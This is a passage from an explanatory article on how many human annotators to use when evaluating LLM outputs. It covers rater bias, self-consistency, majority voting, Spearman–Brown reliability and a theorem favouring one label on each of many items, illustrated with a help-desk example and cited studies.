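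The study had no panels, so it doesn't test whether one owner does better than a panel. Shankar and colleagues suggest majority voting as one possible response to inconsistent grading, and say tools for several graders must handle disagreement.

### Personal bias

A project with only one expert can't measure agreement between annotators or tell whether the expert is unusually strict. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. A project that hired only one of them could have reported stigma in as few as a quarter of the items or as many as two thirds.

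A smaller bias appears in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), where four people rated LLM behaviour over simulated days of conversation. One rater averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Those three agreed closely with each other (weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95) but less closely with the first rater (about 0.69).

A constant offset like this can change which outputs pass a fixed cutoff, but not how they rank. When several annotators split up the items and each item gets one label, their biases can partly cancel out. When one expert labels everything, that expert's bias affects every label, and collecting more labels from the same expert won't reduce it.

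### How often people agree with themselves

Relying on one expert means assuming that the expert would give the same label next month. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes three properties that Krippendorff distinguishes: stability (one person repeats their own labels), reproducibility (different people produce the same labels), and accuracy (labels match a given standard). An expert's agreement with their own earlier labels measures only stability, but unstable labels also lower reproducibility and accuracy.

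Researchers rarely check whether an annotator gives the same item the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 publications on language technology and found only 56 that reported this check. They then asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four tasks, and to label them again two weeks later.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
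|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Two crowdworkers disagreed on about 33% of the labels, and one crowdworker disagreed with their own earlier labels on about 26%. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from each annotator's own inconsistency. But the researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. The crowdworkers were also not domain experts.

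Experts can be much more consistent when the criterion is precise. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged on two separate days whether the level of a protein in the same tumour samples passed a cutoff. They gave the same verdict both times in 95.9% of cases at a cutoff of 1% and 91.4% at a cutoff of 50%, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.83.

Experts are less consistent on borderline cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier figures for pathologists who reread biopsies they had already diagnosed. They gave the same diagnosis again for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

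Expertise helps less when the question is open-ended. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers didn't know that one idea would appear in both rounds. That idea's overall scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.59 between rounds. On the scale from 0 to 10, a single researcher's score had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary inconsistency. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.28 for clarity to 0.63 for acceptability.

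The researchers' scores varied, but the weight they gave to qualities such as originality did not detectably change. This is some evidence that an expert can be trusted to define the standard, even if that expert applies it unevenly.

Even an expert who wrote the labelling scheme may apply it inconsistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), the person who wrote a scheme used it three times, five weeks to ten months apart, to divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". Kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The task is very different from judging a help desk, and the scheme named the functions without defining them. But a product expert who has never defined "helpful" is in a somewhat similar position.

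While reading the automated judge's critiques at Honeycomb, Carter realised that some of his own verdicts on edge cases had been inconsistent.

### Relabelling and a second annotator

The easiest way to check an expert's consistency is to have them label a sample again without seeing their first labels. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, a single senior pathologist reread every pretreatment biopsy slide after eight weeks, blind to the original readings. Blinding matters because people tend to leave their own labels unchanged. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that people reviewing marked translation errors changed their own earlier annotations least, other people's more, and automatic ones most. The reviewers also found errors they had missed the first time, so rereading with the old labels visible is a good way to correct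 a dataset, though it measures consistency poorly.

The gap between the expert's two rounds of labeling should be long enough for the expert to forget the first labels. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks, partly because earlier studies found that consistency fell over longer intervals. A longer gap also gives the expert's standards more time to change, so a self-agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the interval is reported too.

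Suppose the shop's expert relabels 50 replies and changes five of the labels. Self-agreement is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. If all five changes are from "accept" to "reject", the expert may have become stricter. If they go both ways, ordinary inconsistency is more likely. At the 50% cutoff, the pathologists changed 171 verdicts from negative to positive and 207 from positive to negative, so there was little sign of a general shift. The shop should also record when it changes a rule, so that labels changed because it improved the rule on purpose aren't mistaken for the expert's inconsistency.

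Drift can also make a product seem to improve. Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted an idea-selection system to match the first round of ratings, and its apparent gains in the second round disappeared after they corrected for changes in how people scored a repeated idea. The result is weak evidence that the adjustment achieved nothing, because the correction relied on one noisy score per person in each round. The shop could check for drift the same way, by mixing old replies into each new batch. If the old replies get better marks than before, the expert has probably become more lenient.

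Having the same expert relabel the outputs can't reveal a consistent bias or a gap in their knowledge, so detecting these problems takes another person. An expert who always favours long replies will favour them again, and one who hasn't heard about the new returns policy will make the same mistake twice.

That person doesn't have to label everything. In one set of counselling sessions in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), one expert rated every session and a second independently rated 15%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80. The shop would need a larger share, because 15% of its 100 replies is only 15. With so few, the margin of error on kappa would be about ±0.5 at A and B's level of agreement. The shared replies also need to vary in quality. In another set from the same study, raters who shared six sessions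 came within one point of each other 94% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24, partly because the sessions differed so little in quality.

A second annotator can expose an unusual standard, an ambiguous rule or a careless slip, and the expert can still make the final decision. But with only two annotators, you can't tell which one is unusual. In the stigma study, the new annotator stood out only because there were two others to compare with. If the second annotator learned the job from the first, the two may share a bias that comparing their labels won't reveal.

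Checking whether annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other can suggest why labels differ. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that people who agree with themselves but not with each other probably have different views, while people who do neither may be facing an ambiguous item or working carelessly. Their test didn't confirm this. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these classes didn't match the patterns of agreement, and the researchers often disagreed about the classes.

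Neither check shows whether customers share the expert's standard. If a company's expert is a founder or executive, Hamel.dev advises regularly testing that person's assumptions against user feedback.

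## A panel of three to five and a combined label

When two annotators disagree on a pass/fail question, a third breaks the tie, so a panel of three always has a majority. Projects that score replies on a scale usually average the scores instead. Both methods produce one combined label per item, which is less affected by one person's careless mistake. Korn and Welty report that most researchers settle for one to five annotators per item.

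### Where three to five came from

The usual source for the number is Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They tested whether untrained people could replace expert annotators, who were slow and expensive. For each of five language tasks that experts had already labelled, they collected ten labels per item from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments.

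In one of these tasks, workers read 100 news headlines and rated how strongly each expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. Six experts had also rated the headlines, and Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's ratings followed those of the other five. They then averaged the ratings of two workers, three workers and so on, until the average followed the experts' ratings as closely as a single expert's did. Across all seven scales, this took four workers.

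The number of workers needed varied widely around that average. Two were enough to match one expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but it took five for the overall positive or negative rating, seven for joy and nine for surprise. Even ten workers fell short of one expert on fear.

Pandita and colleagues object that the habit of collecting three to five labels comes from work on machine learning, not on evaluating its results. Snow and colleagues were looking for cheap training data, and they never tested whether four labels per item are enough to tell which of two models is better. But their figure of four came from comparing averaged labels with expert ones, not from training a model. When they trained a simple program to predict the emotions, using one worker label per headline gave better results than using a single expert's labels on five of the seven scales. They suspected this was because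 several workers had contributed to each set of labels, which diluted any one person's bias.

The 2008 study is therefore weak support for using three to five annotators in every project. Its experiment on training data suggests using fewer. For evaluation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common ways of comparing models. Some projects already use more annotators for evaluation than for training. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), a dataset of ratings of AI-made images and videos, averages at least 3 raters per training item and at least 12 per test item.

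### How much a majority vote helps

Suppose each annotator has a probability *q* of labelling a pass/fail item correctly, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. All three members of a panel are right with probability *q*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*), since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is

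*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*) = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If *q* is 0.7, one annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of five 84%.

| One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

When annotators are right more than half the time, each added pair raises accuracy less than the pair before. In the 70% row, accuracy rises by about 8 percentage points from one annotator to three, and by about 5 from three to five. Three labels cost three times as much as one, and Dorner and Hardt proved that for some purposes the extra money is better spent on labeling more items.

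Panels usually have an odd number of members because, if a coin toss settles ties, two annotators are exactly as accurate as one, and four are exactly as accurate as three.

### When more annotators make the label worse

In the bottom row of the table, each annotator is wrong more often than right, so adding annotators makes the combined label less accurate. The function that only 10% of programmers judged correctly is an extreme example. Few annotators are wrong this often across a whole dataset, but many could be on particular items, and average accuracy doesn't show which ones.

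Suppose the shop's annotators are right 80% of the time on 80 ordinary replies, but only 30% of the time on 20 replies that depend on the new returns policy. Their average accuracy is 70%. On average, a majority of three will label 76 of the 100 replies correctly, and a majority of five will label 79 correctly. A larger panel drawn from the same people would average no more than about 80, because its majority is more likely to be wrong on the 20 policy replies. Telling the annotators about the policy would help more than hiring additional ones.

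The formula also fails if annotators influence each other. Suppose the others copy A's verdicts from a shared spreadsheet on the same random half of the replies. If each person is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 74% of the time, compared with 78% if they all worked independently. A majority of five is right 77% of the time instead of 84%. Annotators trained on the same outdated handbook also make some of the same errors.

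Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* describes a related problem at Google, where two groups of generalists and one group of experts labelled the same ads for policy violations. The generalists who used the old labelling tools agreed with each other more than the experts did, but they seemed to flag too many ads. The generalists with new tools agreed less, yet their labels were closer to the experts', especially after averaging. Someone choosing between the two generalist groups by internal agreement would have picked the worse one. Hiring more people to use the old tools would have made the labels more stable but left the same excess of flagged ads.

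### How much averaging helps

For numerical scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the mean of *k* ratings is

*k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*).

The formula treats each rating as the item's true score plus a random error. Averaging *k* ratings doesn't change the differences between true scores, but it divides the error variance by *k*. In the earlier example, real differences between replies contribute a variance of 0.6 and differences between annotators contribute 0.4, so the intraclass correlation, *r*, is 0.6. With three annotators, the annotator variance falls to about 0.13, and reliability rises to 0.6 / 0.73, or 0.82.

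| Reliability of one rating | Mean of three | Mean of five | Annotators needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 16 |

The last column is 4(1 − *r*)/*r*, rounded up, which comes from setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *k*. A panel of three reaches 0.8 only if *r* is at least 0.57, and a panel of five only if *r* is at least 0.44. Three to five annotators are therefore enough for questions on which individual annotators are already fairly consistent, but can be far too few for harder questions. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) cites a 2015 study of machine translation in which non-experts' scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with the correct scores.

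In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, four experts rated how helpful each of 24 counselling sessions was in one of the sets. One expert's rating had a reliability of 0.53, from which the formula predicts a reliability of 0.82 for the mean of four. The study reports the same figure, even though any two experts gave a session the same score only 47% of the time.

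In this formula, the "true score" is the average score that an unlimited number of similar annotators would give, whether or not that score is right. If they all overrate long replies, the true score of a long reply is too high, and adding annotators only makes the estimate of that inflated score more precise.

### Reliability of one rating and of the average

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested these ideas on WordSim-353, a dataset for testing whether a program can tell how similar two words are. Thirteen people had rated each of its 353 word pairs from 1 to 10, and researchers use only the mean rating for each pair. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of ratings on Mechanical Turk, again with 13 per pair. Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets was 0.574 when they compared one rating per pair from each set and 0.940 when they compared the means of all 13.

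The second figure is the k-rater reliability, the reliability of a label combined from *k* annotators. Wong and Paritosh argue that projects which use combined labels should report it, because the usual single-rater figure understates the quality of the data. A dataset's averages may be very stable even if its single-rater reliability is 0.574, which looks doubtful. They leave open whether the familiar cut-offs for kappa should apply to k-rater reliability.

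They also want projects to keep reporting the single-rater figure, because it describes the labelling process, while the k-rater figure describes the finished data. They acknowledge that some readers may be uneasy when a project raises reliability by collecting more ratings instead of improving its instructions.

Suppose the shop asks ten people to score each reply's "tone", and half think this means politeness while the other half think it means the brand's chatty style. The averages might reach a reliability of 0.8, but they would mix two qualities, and a manager who saw a low score wouldn't know what to fix. A single-rater reliability of 0.3 would be a reason to check the instructions. Better instructions might also save money. If they raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.6, the shop could reach 0.8 with three annotators instead of ten, and would need 7,000 fewer labels for 1,000 replies. But rewriting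 the instructions can't remove all disagreement, because people who understand a question the same way may still disagree about whether a joke is funny.

Confusing the reliability of individual ratings with that of their mean can lead a project to choose its panel size for the wrong reason. To decide how many people should rate AI-made images, *ImagenHub* (2023) had ten people rate 15 images. Alpha was about 0.70 with three raters and 0.64 with ten. The researchers concluded that the score became slightly less reliable with more raters, and they chose three. But alpha describes the reliability of individual ratings, not of their mean. Putting these alphas into the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.88 for the mean of three ratings and 0.95 for the mean of ten. Three raters may still have been a sensible choice to save money, especially since the mean score barely changed with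 more.

Removing outliers before measuring agreement produces a third kind of figure. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five preferences per pair of replies, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. They discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first reply. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the combined label favours the second reply and doesn't reflect the two annotators who preferred the first. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and attribute it partly to this filtering. That figure is unsuitable as *r* when planning a new project, because it doesn't measure how often two annotators agree before filtering.

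### Using a pilot to choose K

A buyer can estimate *r* before committing to a panel by having two people label the same small sample. Wong and Paritosh tested this method on one of their new datasets. They drew two ratings per word pair, calculated *r*, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of averages of up to 13 ratings. The predictions closely followed the values they had measured directly. Measuring the reliability of a 13-rating average directly takes 26 ratings per pair instead of two.

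The shop could take 50 typical replies and have two annotators score each one separately. If the intraclass correlation is 0.45, then by the formula five annotators would be enough for a reliability of 0.8. But with only 50 replies, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 0.20 to 0.64, so the panel might need anywhere from 3 to 16 members. With 200 replies, the interval would be about 0.33 to 0.55, and the panel would need between 4 and 9. A 50-reply pilot can show that a question is hopelessly vague, but it can't reliably show whether the panel needs three members or seven.

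The pilot replies should also vary as much as the shop's ordinary replies do. A pilot of only borderline cases would lower *r*, and the formula would overestimate how many annotators the shop needs. If the pilot leads the shop to rewrite its instructions, the shop needs to estimate *r* again from a fresh sample.

Pass/fail labels are harder to plan for. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula that gives the reliability of a majority vote from that of individual labels, and the Spearman–Brown formula is only a rough substitute. Suppose half of all replies are acceptable and each annotator is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators will have a kappa of 0.16, and the formula then gives 0.36 for panels of three. But the majority votes of two separate panels of three would have a kappa of only 0.32. Majority voting loses some information because a three-to-nothing vote and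 a two-to-one vote produce the same label. A direct way to measure the reliability of the combined labels is to have a second panel label a sample of the same items, then calculate kappa between the two panels' combined labels.

### Panels in recent projects

Many recent projects use the pilot to improve the instructions and choose the size of the panel by custom or budget. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a ServiceNow study of synthetic speech, used three professional linguists, who first labelled 50 samples, discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. They then marked recordings as perfect or flawed on ten aspects of speech, and a majority vote settled each label. Alpha ranged from 0.46 for expressiveness to 0.82 for syllable stress. The study used three raters for both, although stress would need a much smaller panel than expressiveness. The alpha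 values may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers favoured unanimous items when they trimmed the dataset.

Bamgbose and colleagues call three raters the practical minimum for a stable estimate of alpha. This supports using three people to measure agreement, but it doesn't show that a majority vote of three is accurate enough. The minimum isn't strict either, since Wong and Paritosh got good predictions from two ratings per item across 353 items.

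*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) likewise treats three ratings as the usual minimum, and 77% of the tasks in its pilot had at least that many. Yet when evaluators rated the criteria for scoring those tasks, alpha was negative for eight of the twelve teaching skills the benchmark covers. A larger panel would not solve this, because if *r* is zero, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of zero for any number of annotators.

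A pilot doesn't guarantee that the remaining disagreement is genuine. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guidelines after a pilot of about 50 samples, then collected five labels per sample. All five annotators chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people picking at random from five categories would all differ only about 4% of the time. The rate of agreement between pairs of annotators would be more informative.

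Training can reduce misunderstandings before the main labelling starts. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), five junior doctors rated LLM-written summaries of patients' records. They first studied three examples that senior doctors had scored, attended a live training session and practised. They then scored three more cases independently, and the researchers checked that their scores agreed before giving them the full set.

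Some projects vary the size of the panel within a single dataset. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a benchmark of how well LLMs write in Russian. Experts scored 11,500 texts on criteria that depended on the task.

| Kind of criterion in POLLUX | Annotators per score |
|---|---|
| Specific to a task or a style of writing | 2 |
| General quality | 3 |
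| Subjective, such as usefulness | 3 |
| Critical violations | 5 |

Martynov and colleagues assigned no more annotators to subjective criteria than to general ones. They assigned two to the specialised criteria because they couldn't find more experts. They averaged the scores for most criteria, but removed a sample if even one annotator reported a critical violation.

When one flag is enough to label a text a violation, five annotators catch more violations than they would by majority vote. If each independently notices a particular violation half the time, at least one of the five will notice it 97% of the time, while a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. The rule also produces more false alarms. If each annotator independently wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, the five together will flag nearly 10%. The right panel size therefore depends on how the project combines the labels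 as well as on how reliable the annotators are.

Labelling POLLUX took 24,447 hours and cost about $262,000, so adding a third expert for every specialised score would have been expensive. Martynov and colleagues point out that when two experts agree, a third couldn't change the majority vote. Only 15,300 of the 159,632 final samples had two experts who disagreed, and removing those samples didn't change the ranking of the models.

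The help desk could save money in the same way. A and B agree on 70 of the 100 replies, so a third annotator needs to read only the other 30. The shop pays for 230 labels instead of 300 and gets the same majority verdicts. But because the third annotator doesn't read the 70, the shop can't tell which of those verdicts would have been unanimous.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests predicting from an item's content how much people will disagree about it, then assigning more annotators to the divisive items. Its predictions correlated moderately with actual disagreement. But the models often underestimated disagreement on items where annotators took opposite sides, which is where extra annotators would matter most. For now, two labels on each item are probably a safer guide to which items need a third.

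## One label on each of many outputs

A third label for a reply that already has two costs as much as a first label for a new reply. Dorner and Hardt proved that labeling the new reply is the better use of the money when the aim is to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers and the budget is large enough.

### Choosing between two automated judges

Suppose the shop has two automated judges that mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and it can afford 900 human labels to decide which judge to keep. It can label 900 replies once each, or label 300 replies three times each and take the majority vote. Either way, it keeps the judge that matches more of the resulting labels. The same setup applies to reward models that pick the better of two replies.

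The theorem assumes that every reply has a correct label and that the shop draws both the replies and the annotators at random. It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently and that, on every reply, an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, the correct label is the one that most of the annotator population would choose. The theorem therefore doesn't cover replies that most annotators get wrong, such as the ones about the new returns policy. It applies to testing finished classifiers, not to training them.

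### Why three labels are not worth the price

Only the replies on which the two judges differ help show which is more accurate. On each of these, the judge that matches the human label scores a point. If every label were right, the better judge's lead, averaged over all replies, would equal its true advantage in accuracy. Each wrong label gives the point to the wrong judge, so if labels are right with probability *q*, the expected lead shrinks to 2*q* − 1 times the true advantage. With *q* = 0.8 and a true advantage of 5 percentage points, the expected lead is 3 percentage points.

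A majority of three is right more often than one annotator, so it restores some of the lead. Substituting the majority-vote formula from the previous section into 2*q* − 1 shows that the lead grows by a factor of 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*). But the same money covers a third as many replies, which increases the random error in the average by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Three labels would be better only if the lead grew by more than that. It grows by a factor of 1.32 when *q* = 0.8, and the factor never exceeds 1.5, the limit it approaches when annotators are barely better than chance.

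| Labels per reply | Majority is right (*q* = 0.8) | Growth in lead (*q* = 0.8) | Largest possible growth | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.47 | 1.88 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 99% | 1.63 | 2.71 | 3.32 |

Suppose one judge is right on 85% of replies and the other on 80%, their errors are independent, and each label is right 80% of the time. If the shop spreads 900 labels over 900 replies, one per reply, it picks the better judge about 95% of the time. With three labels on each of 300 replies, it does so about 89% of the time, and with five on each of 180, about 85%.

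The same arithmetic gives a rough value for expertise. An expert who is always right would increase the lead by a factor of 1.67 (1/0.6) over annotators who are right 80% of the time. Three times as many ordinary labels would increase it by a factor of 1.73, so an expert who charged three times as much per label would be slightly worse value. If the ordinary annotators were right only 70% of the time, an expert's label would be worth about six times the price of one of theirs. These figures assume that the annotators' mistakes are random. An expert is worth much more if the others share a misconception.

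### From the rough argument to a proof

The comparison with √3 in Dorner and Hardt's paper comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability of picking the better classifier. The bound is higher with one label per item, but this doesn't prove that the actual probability is higher, because the bound may be further below the actual probability for one design than for the other.

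With a large test set, picking the wrong classifier is a rare event. Dorner and Hardt therefore turned to large-deviation theory, the branch of probability concerned with how quickly rare events become rarer as a sample grows. Its central result, Cramér's theorem, gives the exact exponential rate. If an item gives the better classifier a point with probability *x*, the worse one a point with probability *y*, and neither a point with probability *z*, then in the long run each extra item multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by about

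2√(*xy*) + *z*.

With the shop's two judges and one label per reply, *x* is 0.16, *y* is 0.13 and *z* is 0.71. Three labels on three different replies multiply the chance of error by 0.9953, while three labels on one reply multiply it by 0.9973. This difference compounds, so after 3,000 labels the chance of error is at most 0.9% with one label per reply and at most 6.6% with three. Most of the proof shows that the chance of error falls faster with one label per reply for every combination of accuracies that the assumptions allow.

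Cramér's theorem describes what happens as the number of items grows without limit, so the result doesn't specify how large a budget it requires. In one of Dorner and Hardt's examples, the bounds guarantee that one label per item beats three when the budget is at least about 1,800 labels. To check smaller budgets, they calculated the probabilities for almost five billion combinations, with 1 to 1,001 items and 3 to 11 labels per item. One label per item was at least as good every time, apart from differences of around one part in a trillion that they attribute to rounding. They conjecture that the result holds for budgets of any size.

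Under the sharper bounds, 1,500 single labels are enough to find the best of about 17 classifiers with 95% confidence, if the labels and the other classifiers are 75% accurate and the best classifier is 10 points more accurate than the others. Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee that confidence with 1,500 labels, even for a choice between two classifiers.

### When one label is the wrong choice

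Single labels can identify the better of two judges while giving a poor estimate of how good it is. If a judge is right on 90% of replies and the labels are right on 80%, the two match only 74% of the time, counting the cases where both are wrong. Labelling more replies makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 90%. Taking the majority of three labels per reply would raise the match rate to 82%, and a majority of eleven would raise it to 89%. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for projects that need a classifier's exact accuracy.

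The shop could also correct the figure if it knew *q*. It can estimate *q* by having two annotators label the same small sample and measuring how often they agree. For example, two annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of replies (0.8² + 0.2²). The correction fails if the annotators share a bias or tend to err on the same replies as the judge.

Label errors do more harm when they favour the weaker judge. Suppose the judges disagree on 100 replies, and the better judge is right on 60 of them. The weaker judge and the annotators are both too generous to long replies, so the annotators correctly label only 70% of those 60 replies, but 95% of the other 40. On average, single labels give the better judge 44 points and the weaker one 56. Labelling more replies would only make the shop surer of the wrong choice. With majority voting, the better judge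 gets 47 points from three annotators, just over 50 from five, and 55 from eleven.

The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. Dorner and Hardt argue that this is usually reasonable, because a good classifier may fail mainly on hard items, where annotators also make more mistakes. But the assumption could fail if the worse classifier was trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors. The theorem also assumes that majority voting does not improve the labels much more on the items that favour the better classifier. Even when label errors favoured the worse classifier, one label per item did better in about two thirds of the settings in the numerical search.

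*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) is similarly cautious, citing the theorem as a result for large budgets under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. Whether the theorem extends to three or more categories is an open problem. In that case, the most common label can win with less than half the votes, and Dorner and Hardt think the extra information in such votes might sometimes make repeated labels competitive.

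They also leave open what happens when a project buys a third label only if the first two disagree, as the help desk could do with A and B. At *q* = 0.8, this scheme uses an average of 2.32 labels per reply, so the lead would have to grow by a factor of √2.32, or 1.52, but it still grows by a factor of only 1.32. By this rough calculation, the scheme narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Repeated labels are still useful when a team is designing a test. Dorner and Hardt advise first collecting several labels on a small sample to find ambiguous instructions and see how annotators' backgrounds affect their answers. The team can then rewrite the task or assign items to people with relevant expertise, so that most annotators would label each item as intended. Dorner and Hardt recommend switching to single labels once the instructions and the pool of annotators are fixed.

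### Evidence from translation ratings

The theorem covers judges that give one of two labels, but many projects compare LLMs by averaging numerical scores. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* tested single ratings for such scores, using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations, with each document rated by three professional translators. The Google researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling these ratings, then checked how often a repeat study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For the same total number of ratings, one rating per document consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

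Single ratings worked even though the translators often disagreed about individual documents. The study measured how similarly two translators ranked the systems, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For English–Chinese, the correlation averaged 0.29 on single documents but was 0.85 across all the documents two translators shared. For English–German, the figures were 0.40 and 0.69. Much of the disagreement on single documents therefore averages out over a whole test.

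The study compared only one rating with two, and all the raters were experts.

Stability also depends on who labels which outputs. In the English–German data, it was roughly twice as high when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when assignment was unrestricted. If the shop compares two LLMs, the same person should therefore label both models' answers to each email. Otherwise one model may happen to get the more lenient annotators.

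When each item gets only one label, the items can also be divided among several annotators. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each rater labels. Suppose annotators' acceptance rates differ with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With three annotators, the standard error of the estimated acceptance rate will still be about 5.8 points after a million replies. With 30 annotators, it can fall to 1.8 points.

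### When items cost money

Dorner and Hardt's third exception is for items that are expensive to obtain. Survey statisticians have long had a rule for a similar problem, in which visiting another village costs much more than interviewing another woman in a village the team has already reached. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, use a version from William Cochran's 1977 textbook to choose the number of interviews per village. The same rule gives the best K for estimating an average score when outputs take the place of villages and labels take the place of interviews.

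Let *V*<sub>b</sub> be the variance between items, meaning real differences in quality, and *V*<sub>w</sub> the variance within items, meaning differences between annotators who score the same item. The variance of the average over N items with K labels each is

(*V*<sub>b</sub> + *V*<sub>w</sub>/K) / N.

Extra labels reduce only the *V*<sub>w</sub> part, while extra items reduce both. If preparing an item costs *c*<sub>i</sub> and a label costs *c*<sub>l</sub>, a budget of B covers N = B / (*c*<sub>i</sub> + K*c*<sub>l</sub>) items. Substituting this for N gives a variance of

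(*c*<sub>i</sub> + K*c*<sub>l</sub>)(*V*<sub>b</sub> + *V*<sub>w</sub>/K) / B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. The term K*c*<sub>l</sub>*V*<sub>b</sub> grows with K because repeated labels use up money for new items. The term *c*<sub>i</sub>*V*<sub>w</sub>/K shrinks because repeated labels average out the annotators' differences. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

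K = √[ (*c*<sub>i</sub>/*c*<sub>l</sub>) × (*V*<sub>w</sub>/*V*<sub>b</sub>) ].

If an item costs four times as much as a label, and the variance within items is twice the variance between them, K is √8, or about 3. The table shows what $840 buys in that case, with items at $4, labels at $1, *V*<sub>b</sub> = 1 and *V*<sub>w</sub> = 2.

| Labels per item | Items | Total labels | Standard error of the average |
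|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 168 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 105 | 420 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 0.141 |

With ten labels per item, the project collects more than three times as many labels as with one, but its average is less precise. Using two or four labels per item instead of three makes hardly any difference.

When items are free, the formula gives zero labels per item, so the best choice is the minimum of one. This agrees with Dorner and Hardt, although their theorem is about picking a winner rather than the precision of an average.

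The variance ratio *V*<sub>w</sub>/*V*<sub>b</sub> equals (1 − *r*)/*r*, where *r* is the intraclass correlation. The next table gives the best whole number of labels per item.

| Reliability of one rating (*r*) | Item costs the same as a label | 4 times as much | 10 times | 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
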